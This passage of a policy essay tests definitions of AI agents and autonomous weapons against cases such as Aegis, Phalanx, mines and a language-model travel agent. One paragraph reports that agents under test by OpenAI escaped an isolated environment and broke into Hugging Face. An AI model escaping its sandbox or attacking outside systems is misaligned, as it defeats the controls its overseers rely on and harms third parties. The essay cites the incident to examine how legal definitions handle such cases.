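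According to the framework, there is no consensus on what an agent is, so it lists common features instead. Agents usually have "some degree of independent planning, decision-making, and action-taking" over several steps towards a goal that a user has set. The framework covers only agents built on generative AI models, though it notes that other agents follow fixed rules.

That limit excludes every old machine in the test. Without it, "some degree" of independent planning would leave it unclear whether the execution algorithm and Aegis qualify, for much the same reason as in California. Like "stochastic", the limit refers to a technique and could go out of date. This matters less in guidance, which an agency can revise quickly. IMDA issued version 1.5 four months after the first version, with changes based on comments from more than 60 companies.

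IMDA clearly covers the approval-seeking agent. It describes four levels of human involvement, and at one of them a person reviews and approves every action. At the others, the agent asks before significant steps such as payments, asks only at critical points such as a payment above a set amount, or does not ask at all. IMDA also warns that approval can fail through automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily, and suggests that organisations monitor how often people overrule an agent and how long they take to respond.

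IMDA separates an agent's autonomy from its "action-space", the range of things it can do. This depends on which tools the agent may use and what permissions it has over them. An agent that may only read a customer database has a smaller action-space than one that may also change it, however closely a person supervises either one.

### Osmond and Jego's survey

Permissions are central to the argument of *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026), a survey dated 31 March. It compares how eleven sources define or describe agentic AI with technical documents from six developers: Anthropic, Google Cloud, OpenAI, Microsoft, C3.ai and Meta. The EU AI Act is the only statute among the eleven sources. The others include the OECD and G7 principles, a US risk framework from NIST, European and British data-protection guidance, official guidance from New Zealand and New South Wales, an academic working paper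 and a press release from the Bank of Singapore.

Osmond and Jego find four recurring mistakes:

- **Anthropomorphism.** Many definitions describe software as reasoning, judging or deciding. Osmond and Jego object that a language model predicts text and that the surrounding code turns this text into actions.
- **Architectural conflation.** The European Data Protection Supervisor and a European Commission report reserve "agentic AI" for groups of agents, although one model with tools can do just as much harm.
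- **The "levels of autonomy" fallacy.** The AI Act and NIST treat autonomy as a matter of degree. Osmond and Jego see a change of structure, from a model that answers once to a model that runs in a loop and calls tools.
- **The learning and memory myth.** Some guidance describes agents as learning while they work. In a standard agent the model stays fixed, and the software feeds it stored text from earlier sessions.

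The objection to groups of agents is convincing, and the travel agent example supports it. The point about learning is also convincing, and it applies equally to the ship counter in an influence mine. The complaint about human vocabulary is weaker, because weapon definitions have used "select" for years without implying that a Harpy has a mind. A drafter can safely use such a verb if the text makes clear what the machine has to do.

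The third objection is partly right. Whether a model runs in a loop with tools is a yes-or-no question, but how often the loop stops for a person is a matter of degree, as IMDA's four levels show. Loops also predate AI agents. Phalanx, for example, searches, fires, checks the result and searches again.

Osmond and Jego conclude from these mistakes that regulators overlook the settings that give an agent its powers. They name four: the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions; permissions, which determine which outside services the agent can use through their interfaces (APIs); sandboxing, which confines the agent to an isolated part of a computer; and orchestration code, which runs the loop. A rule about an agent's "judgment" could fail to cover a developer who had given the agent permission to delete a database.

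Desai and Riedl agree that such controls matter. They argue that APIs restrict software arguably more tightly than the law restricts a human agent. An employee can still sign a contract after being forbidden to, but a program cannot make a payment without access to the payment service.

However, the survey is too narrow to show that laws miss these settings. It compares definitions, but a law can regulate permissions through the duties it imposes even if its definition doesn't mention them. For Singapore, Osmond and Jego examined the general AI framework of 2020, although the framework for agents had appeared two months before their article. The current version of the agent framework covers permissions at length. Warner's draft, published after the survey, would have NIST identify or develop standards for limited and revocable credentials. The claim holds for several of the texts Osmond and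 Jego read, but some newer texts already do what they recommend.

### Their proposed definition

Osmond and Jego offer drafters a definition based on the developers' documents. An agentic AI system is an "autonomous computational system" that meets these conditions:

- It pursues defined goals by "autonomously perceiving context, planning, and executing multi-step actions".
- It does so through "access to tools, external systems, and other agents".
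- It works "with minimal human intervention once objectives are set".
- It adapts its behaviour "based on human feedback".
- It operates "within prescribed instructions and guardrails".

Read literally, "and other agents" excludes any agent that works alone, which is the mistake Osmond and Jego found in the European texts. Osmond and Jego clearly don't intend this, so for the verdicts here, "and" is read as "or". The user's corrections are also counted as human feedback. The definition then covers the unsupervised agent.

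Phalanx, the Harpy and the circuit breaker fall outside the definition because they don't plan, but follow steps that engineers worked out beforehand. The definition doesn't settle whether Aegis in automatic mode and the execution algorithm qualify, because it doesn't specify whether applying a written formula to a new situation counts as planning. The developers' documents offer little help because the developers didn't have warships in mind when they wrote them.

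The definition is under-inclusive because it leaves out the approval-seeking agent. A user who approves every search, click and payment is intervening constantly, so the intervention is not "minimal". Elsewhere in the article, Osmond and Jego describe autonomy as the absence of a confirmation step between the model's output and the action, which also excludes this agent. Yet the approval-seeking agent has the same tools, permissions and loop as the unsupervised one, and Osmond and Jego say these features determine how much harm an agent can do.

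The last condition creates another gap. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that agents it was testing had escaped a supposedly isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Davis Wright Tremaine cites a follow-up investigation that found about 700 agents took part in the attack. Agents that have escaped their limits no longer operate within "prescribed instructions and guardrails", so on a literal reading the definition stopped covering them when the attack began. Read this way, the condition, like Warner's four adjectives, limits regulation to agents that behave well.

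### Which words decide the verdicts

| Test case and mode | E-SIGN | California, June | California, July | AI AGENT Act, June draft | Singapore | Osmond and Jego |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, automatic mode | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Aegis, approval for each launch | Covered | Not covered | Cannot be settled | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
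| Aegis, full automatic mode | Covered | Not covered | Cannot be settled | Not covered | Not covered | Cannot be settled |
| Harpy, after launch | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Market-wide breaker, automatic halt | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Execution algorithm, hand-written rules | Covered | Not covered | Cannot be settled | Not covered | Not covered | Cannot be settled |
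| Language-model agent, unsupervised | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Language-model agent, approval for each step | Covered | Covered | Covered, as approval is a setting | Covered | Covered | Not covered |

The "goal" criterion excludes no system in the table, because no definition requires a machine to set its own goal. Engineers built the Harpy to destroy radars and the circuit breaker to calm a market. "Several steps" excludes at most the circuit breaker, which only compares a number with a trigger and sends a message. "Tools" is hard to apply to hardware. For example, it is unclear whether a gun is a tool that Phalanx uses or part of Phalanx.

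"Planning", or breaking a goal into tasks, separates most of the older automated systems from the new ones. None of the texts defines it precisely enough to determine whether Aegis or the execution algorithm plans.

Wording about supervision has the opposite effect from the one these laws need. Phalanx, the Harpy and the circuit breaker all meet the "minimal human intervention" criterion because they run without help. The criterion excludes only Aegis with approval and the approval-seeking agent, which wait for a person.

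For Aegis, that is the intended answer under a weapons rule, because an operator's approval means that a person has chosen the target. A traveller's approval is treated differently because of whose interests the machine serves. The officer who approves a launch belongs to the same navy that bought Aegis, whereas the company behind an AI travel agent may earn money by steering users towards a more expensive hotel, and users can't see which hotels the agent left out.

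It is also unclear how much user approval takes an agent outside such a definition. Suppose booking the trip takes 40 steps. Human intervention is plainly more than minimal if the user approves every step, and plainly minimal if the user approves none. If the agent asks only before paying, the user intervenes once, but at the most important step. The word "minimal" does not specify whether to judge interventions by their number or their importance. A company that disliked the law could exploit this ambiguity by adding confirmation buttons that most users would press without reading.

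## Repairing a definition and testing it again

Most of the definitions tested earlier misclassified at least one case or left it unsettled, and people in the weapons debate have proposed several ways to do better. Some would require more of a machine before calling it autonomous, and some would exempt weapons already in service. Others would treat autonomy as a matter of degree, assemble a separate definition for each rule, or keep the definition broad and vary the duties. The tests below apply these proposals to the same nine weapons and modes, with the same intended answers for the two purposes of preventing unlawful attacks and controlling new technology.

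### Demanding more of the machine

The UK Ministry of Defence used to define autonomy very narrowly. Its manual on unmanned aircraft, *JDP 0-30.2*, which the ministry has since withdrawn, described an autonomous system as "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" and able to choose among several courses of action without depending on human oversight. The manual added that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and that none yet existed anywhere.

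None of the nine test cases meets this definition. The older weapons only react or follow fixed rules, and even the V2U, if it works as reported, recognises vehicles without any information about why its commander wants them destroyed. For a rule against unlawful attacks, the definition wrongly excludes seven of the nine cases. For a rule on new technology, it wrongly excludes only the V2U, but that is the weapon such a rule most needs to cover.

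Watts, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, told the British Parliament that the British definition set a very high, possibly unattainable standard that was out of step with other states' definitions. It now seems doubtful that the standard is unattainable, because language-model agents already take a broad instruction, such as booking a trip within a budget, and work out the steps. A drone that ran on such a model and had orders to keep a road closed until Thursday would arguably meet the definition, though the manual gave no way to check whether it "understands" the order.

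China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) proposed a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which have at least these five characteristics:

- **Lethality:** the weapon carries enough explosive or other means to kill.
- **Autonomy:** no person intervenes or has control "during the entire process of executing a task".
- **No termination:** nobody can end the operation once it has started.
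- **Indiscriminate killing:** the weapon attacks regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- **Evolution:** it learns from its environment and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

China's list describes none of the nine test cases, although all of them can kill. The autonomy condition excludes Aegis when an operator approves each launch. The termination condition excludes Aegis in full automatic mode. It also excludes Phalanx, as Wyatt's *So Just What Is a Killer Robot?* pointed out about an earlier version of the list. The influence mine, CAPTOR, the Harpy, HARM and the V2U ignore objects that do not fit their settings, so they fail the condition of killing indiscriminately. The contact mine, a nineteenth-century design, comes closest because it fails only the condition on learning.

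States have long deployed weapons they could not deactivate, such as mines and the Harpy, though Wyatt thought it highly unlikely that a state would do so. His better objection is that the law of armed conflict already forbids weapons that nobody can use discriminately, so banning them again adds little.

China could reply that a list of weapons to ban should be narrower than a definition of weapons to regulate. Its paper has a second category, "acceptable" systems, which states would regulate, but people must be able to suspend these systems at any time. A Harpy belongs to neither category, because nobody can suspend it after launch and it does not kill indiscriminately. The same is true of CAPTOR and the influence mine.

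### Internal states and learning

*A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022) defines an autonomous weapon as an artificial agent that can "change its own internal states to achieve a given goal" without another agent's direct intervention. Its users must deploy it to exert kinetic force, and it must be able to "identify, select or attack" a target without such intervention. An internal state is the agent's configuration at a given moment, such as the values in a neural network. Transition rules determine how the agent moves from one state to the next, and an agent that can change those rules is learning. Taddeo and Blanchard class a landmine as automatic rather than autonomous because it has no goal and only reacts to a trigger.

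A tracking radar already changes its internal states without human intervention. If its computer has stored a missile's distance as 2,000 metres and its closing speed as 300 metres a second, it can revise the distance to 1,970 metres a tenth of a second later without a new measurement, then correct that figure when the next echo arrives. An influence mine does something similar when its arming timer runs down or its ship counter drops from three to two.

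The definition therefore covers every test case except the contact mine. For a rule against unlawful attacks, it should not cover HARM or Aegis, but the word "or" brings both in. HARM attacks on its own after its crew has chosen the radar, and Aegis identifies possible targets on its own before an operator approves a launch.

Lundgren and Wood object that no army could lawfully deploy a weapon that met this definition, since nobody could adequately test a system that changes itself. That may be true of a weapon that rewrites its own rules. But Taddeo and Blanchard say that an agent "may also" have this ability, and that rule-based systems qualify. If changing an internal state were enough to make a weapon unlawful, Phalanx would have been unlawful since 1980. The misreading is understandable, because Taddeo and Blanchard elsewhere criticise the American and ICRC definitions for leaving out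 learning.

If the definition said "must" instead of "may", it would cover none of the nine systems. The older weapons do not learn, and nobody has reported that the V2U learns in flight. Requiring learning would also come close to deciding the legal question in advance. Taddeo and Blanchard quote the UN's disarmament research institute, which noted that a system that keeps learning is no longer the system that officials verified. Lundgren and Wood would therefore leave learning out of a general definition and include it in a narrower one that identifies weapons states might want to ban.

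A milder version would require only that the software learned from examples at some point, perhaps before delivery. This covers the V2U and excludes the eight older cases, as a rule on new technology should, but it is a poor rule for preventing unlawful attacks. If engineers replaced the V2U's trained software with hand-written rules for attacking any warm object five to eight metres long on a certain road, the V2U would still attack vehicles that nobody had checked, and it would probably hit more ambulances and delivery vans than before. Yet the learning requirement would exclude it, much as the EU's inference requirement excludes the manager's loan formula.

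### Exempting weapons already in service

Russia (2018) argued that existing military systems that are highly automated or autonomous should not count as lethal autonomous weapons. According to Taddeo and Blanchard, Norway had made a similar exception a year earlier, but only for weapons in use that operate within tight limits of space and time.

An exemption by date is easy to apply because nobody has to inspect any software. If a treaty exempted every type of weapon in service before 2020, it would exclude the eight older cases and keep the V2U. That would again classify every case correctly for a rule on new technology, but it would wrongly exclude six of the older cases if the rule were meant to prevent unlawful attacks. Negotiators would also be tempted to use the date of their own treaty, which would exempt the V2U as well.

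The harder problem is what happens when an exempt weapon receives new software. Suppose a navy installed a Phalanx in 1995 and later gives it a camera and software trained to pick out small boats. The result depends on what the exemption attaches to:

- If it attaches to the type, the upgraded gun is exempt. So is a Phalanx built in 2040 with software that nobody has written yet.
- If it attaches to the individual gun, the 2040 gun is not exempt, but the 1995 gun stays exempt however often the navy replaces its software.
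- If it attaches to the software version, the upgrade ends the exemption, but so does a patch that corrects the clock.

A drafter could write the exemption so that it ends only when a change affects what the weapon can attack, where it can attack or whether its crew can stop it. The patch would then leave the exemption in place, while the boat-recognition software would end it. The exemption would also have to specify whether a new setting counts as a change. A Phalanx crew can already adjust the gun's speed limits, and a low enough limit might let it fire at a slow helicopter. A weapon that learned in use would be even harder to regulate this way, because it could lose its exemption without anyone noticing.

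### Grading autonomy

Some governments would replace the yes-or-no question of whether a system is autonomous with levels of autonomy. In its *position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW 5th Review Conference*, China asked states to discuss such levels and the criteria for determining them. In a 2022 paper, it was still calling for "more specific evaluation criteria". *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) reports that most writers regard autonomy as a spectrum, but that there is no accepted benchmark for calling a weapon fully autonomous.

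A simple scale illustrates the difficulty. At level 1 a person approves each attack, at level 2 the weapon attacks unless a person stops it, and at level 3 nobody can stop it. Aegis with approval is at level 1, and Aegis in full automatic mode is at level 2. Mines, CAPTOR and the Harpy are at level 3. HARM doesn't fit any single level, because its crew chooses the target but in practice cannot call the missile back.

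On this scale, a contact mine is more autonomous than Aegis. That makes sense if the levels measure lack of human control. If they measure how complex the machine's behaviour is, the mine ranks lowest and the V2U probably ranks highest. A treaty clause that applied to "level 3 and above" would cover very different weapons depending on which measure its drafters meant.

The boundaries between levels are also unclear. A Phalanx crew can stop the gun, but perhaps not before the first burst, so the Phalanx could be at level 2 or level 3. The scale would need to specify how many seconds a person must have to intervene. A four-level scale has three such boundaries to define, compared with one for a definition with a single cut-off. A single number also hides differences between a machine's functions. Aegis, for example, can track aircraft by itself while it waits for permission to fire.

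### Building a definition for each rule

Lundgren and Wood think the search for one definition of autonomous weapons is a mistake. In their paper of November 2026, they propose a base definition to which drafters add parts for each rule. The base should meet six requirements:

- It is as accurate as possible.
- It is still useful for a broad range of purposes.
- Scientists and non-scientists can both accept it.
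- It does not prejudge later arguments, as a learning requirement would.
- It is neutral about whether the weapons exist yet.
- It is neutral about how people use them, so it covers weapons for attack or defence, against people or objects, lethal or not.

Their base definition covers "machine-based weapon systems" that, when activated and working properly, can "identify, select, and engage targets without contemporaneous human input". "Machine-based" and the condition about working properly address their objections to the Pentagon's wording, which concerned assault dogs and broken weapons. "Contemporaneous" makes clear that setting up the weapon beforehand does not count as human input.

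The base definition leaves out the contact mine if "identifying" means matching a target profile, as it did in the test of the Geneva text. Like the Pentagon's definition, the base definition covers Aegis even when an operator approves each launch. Its other seven results match the intended answers for a rule against unlawful attacks.

One refinement is to specify which functions the machine performs alone. Armed forces often divide an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. A drafter worried about software that proposes targets could name "find" and "target" and leave out "engage". The rule would then cover Aegis in both modes, as the drafter intended.

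Another refinement is to specify whether a weapon's designers meant it to attack people or objects. With "anti-personnel" added, the definition would exclude Phalanx, Aegis, the Harpy and all the naval mines, although each of them can kill a crew. It would cover the V2U only if its designers meant it to attack soldiers as well as vehicles. This narrower definition would suit the ban Stop Killer Robots wants on weapons that target people, and it would not cover ship defences.

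The parts of a repaired definition can bring back old problems. A third refinement adds only "with autonomy of level n", so the drafter has to work out what each level means. A manufacturer might also find that its weapon is autonomous under one rule but not under another, which is inconvenient but follows from judging definitions by their purpose. Lundgren and Wood also want drafters to state openly their political aims for a definition, which is close to writing down the intended answers first.

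The table shows how many of the nine verdicts match the intended answers.

| Definition or repair | Preventing unlawful attacks | Controlling new technology |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's former definition | 2 | 8 |
| China's five characteristics | 2 | 8 |
| Taddeo and Blanchard | 6 | 2 |
| Software must have learned from examples | 3 | 9 |
| Exemption for types in service before 2020 | 3 | 9 |
| Lundgren and Wood's base definition | 7 | 3 |

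No definition could score nine in both columns, because the two purposes require opposite answers in six of the nine cases. A definition can match only one purpose in each of those six cases and both in the other three, so the highest possible total across the two columns is 12.

### Keeping the definition broad and varying the duties

A drafter can also accept a broad definition and make the duties depend on how people use the machine. The Geneva group moved towards this approach in 2023 when it concluded that states should limit the types of target and the duration and scope of operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The ICRC (2026) supported a provision in the later Geneva draft that prohibits using these weapons when their effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the law requires.

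In *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making*, a study for the US Navy, Stumborg, Roh and Rosen (2021) collected 565 possible risks from hundreds of documents and sorted them into 13 groups. The groups include how far commanders can adjust a system's autonomy, how long and over what area a mission runs, and whether the system can be shut down if it misbehaves. They phrased each risk as a question so that officials buying a weapon could turn the question into a requirement that engineers can test.

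Four measures are especially useful: how long the machine runs, the area it can reach, how many actions it can take and whether anyone can stop it. Each needs its own limit. A moored mine attacks once, in one place, perhaps decades after a crew laid it. Knight Capital's router made 4 million trades in 45 minutes. A one-hour limit on running time would cover the mine but not the router, while a limit of 1,000 actions would do the reverse.

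Such limits could also replace vague phrases in definitions of AI agents, like the "minimal human intervention" that Osmond and Jego require. A law could cover every shopping agent and require it to ask its user for approval again after five purchases or $500 of spending, whichever comes first.

A mistake in a threshold does less damage when the threshold triggers a single duty than when it decides whether the definition covers a weapon at all. If a definition covers only weapons that run for more than an hour, no duties apply to a weapon that runs for 59 minutes, whereas if one duty begins after an hour, only that duty is avoided. Crews might restart a weapon every 59 minutes to avoid the limit, so the clock should reset only when someone has checked the area again.

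This approach works less well for a ban, because a weapon is either banned or not. States may also resist a broad definition because they expect later governments to make the duties stricter.

### A worked redraft

The Pentagon's definition, with its exclusions, has room for improvement. For a rule against unlawful attacks, four of its nine verdicts were wrong or unsettled. A redraft could read as follows:

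1. A weapon system is in an autonomous mode if, after activation, its settings allow it to wait or search for a person or object that nobody has individually chosen, and to use force against it.
2. Someone has individually chosen a person or object if they picked it out before launch or approved the attack on it. The choice lapses when the weapon and its operators can no longer tell it from others of the same kind.
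3. Senior officials must review every weapon system that has an autonomous mode, including a mode that an operator could switch on without reprogramming the system.
4. Before using an autonomous mode, a commander must limit how long it runs, where it can attack and how many attacks it can make. If nobody can stop the weapon, it must disarm itself when the time runs out.

The redraft has no list of exclusions. It considers the weapon's current settings instead of what the weapon "can" do, so it leaves out Aegis when an operator approves each launch, though the third clause still requires a review of the equipment. "Wait or search" covers mines but not ordinary artillery shells, which do neither. The test for a contact mine is whether a person chose the ship, so nobody has to decide whether the mine "identifies" it. Under the rule on lapsed choices, drones that lose track of the scattered tanks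 and search for similar ones are in an autonomous mode.

All nine verdicts now match. That is weak evidence, since these nine cases shaped the wording. Four other cases give a fairer test:

- An anti-vehicle landmine in a road should not be covered, because Amended Protocol II already governs it.
- A Brimstone missile with an assigned search area should be covered, because nobody picks the vehicle it hits.
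- A Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile that searches after failing to find its ship should be covered, because it may find a different one.
- Aegis, when an operator approves attacks on eight objects with one press of a button, should be covered. One press is poor evidence that anyone looked at all eight.

The redraft gets only two of these right, because it wrongly covers the landmine and doesn't settle whether one press counts as approving each attack. The Pentagon's wording gets three right, since it excludes mines and covers Aegis in every mode. Only the Tomahawk is unsettled, because of the clause on homing munitions.

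Two small changes deal with these errors. The first clause can exclude any weapon that Amended Protocol II governs. This exclusion covers landmines but not anti-ship mines at sea. The second clause can require an operator to approve each attack separately.

| Test case and mode | Intended answer | Pentagon's definition | First redraft | Second redraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact mine, moored and armed | Covered | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
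| Influence mine, with a ship counter | Covered | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| CAPTOR, activated | Covered | Cannot be settled | Covered | Covered |
| Phalanx, automatic mode | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Aegis, approval for each launch | Not covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Aegis, full automatic mode | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Harpy, after launch | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
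| HARM, fired at a chosen radar | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| V2U, reported mode | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Anti-vehicle landmine | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Brimstone, assigned an area | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Tomahawk, searching for a lost ship | Covered | Cannot be settled | Covered | Covered |
| Aegis, one approval for eight objects | Covered | Covered | Cannot be settled | Covered |
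| **Wrong or unsettled verdicts** | | **5** | **2** | **0** |

A score of zero does not make the second redraft safe to enact, because the four extra cases have now shaped its wording too, so someone else should choose the next test cases. An operator who presses eight buttons without looking would still take Aegis out of the autonomous mode. It is also unclear how far a drone's confidence that it is following the same tank can fall before the choice lapses.

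The redraft would burden the US Navy, which would need senior approval for new naval mines and have to fit them with timers. The timers, at least, are practical, since the mines American aircraft dropped near Haiphong in 1972 had them.

The redraft is worse than the Pentagon's original definition for a government that wants a rule on new technology. Among the first nine cases, the original covers four weapons or modes that such a rule should leave out, and the redraft covers six.
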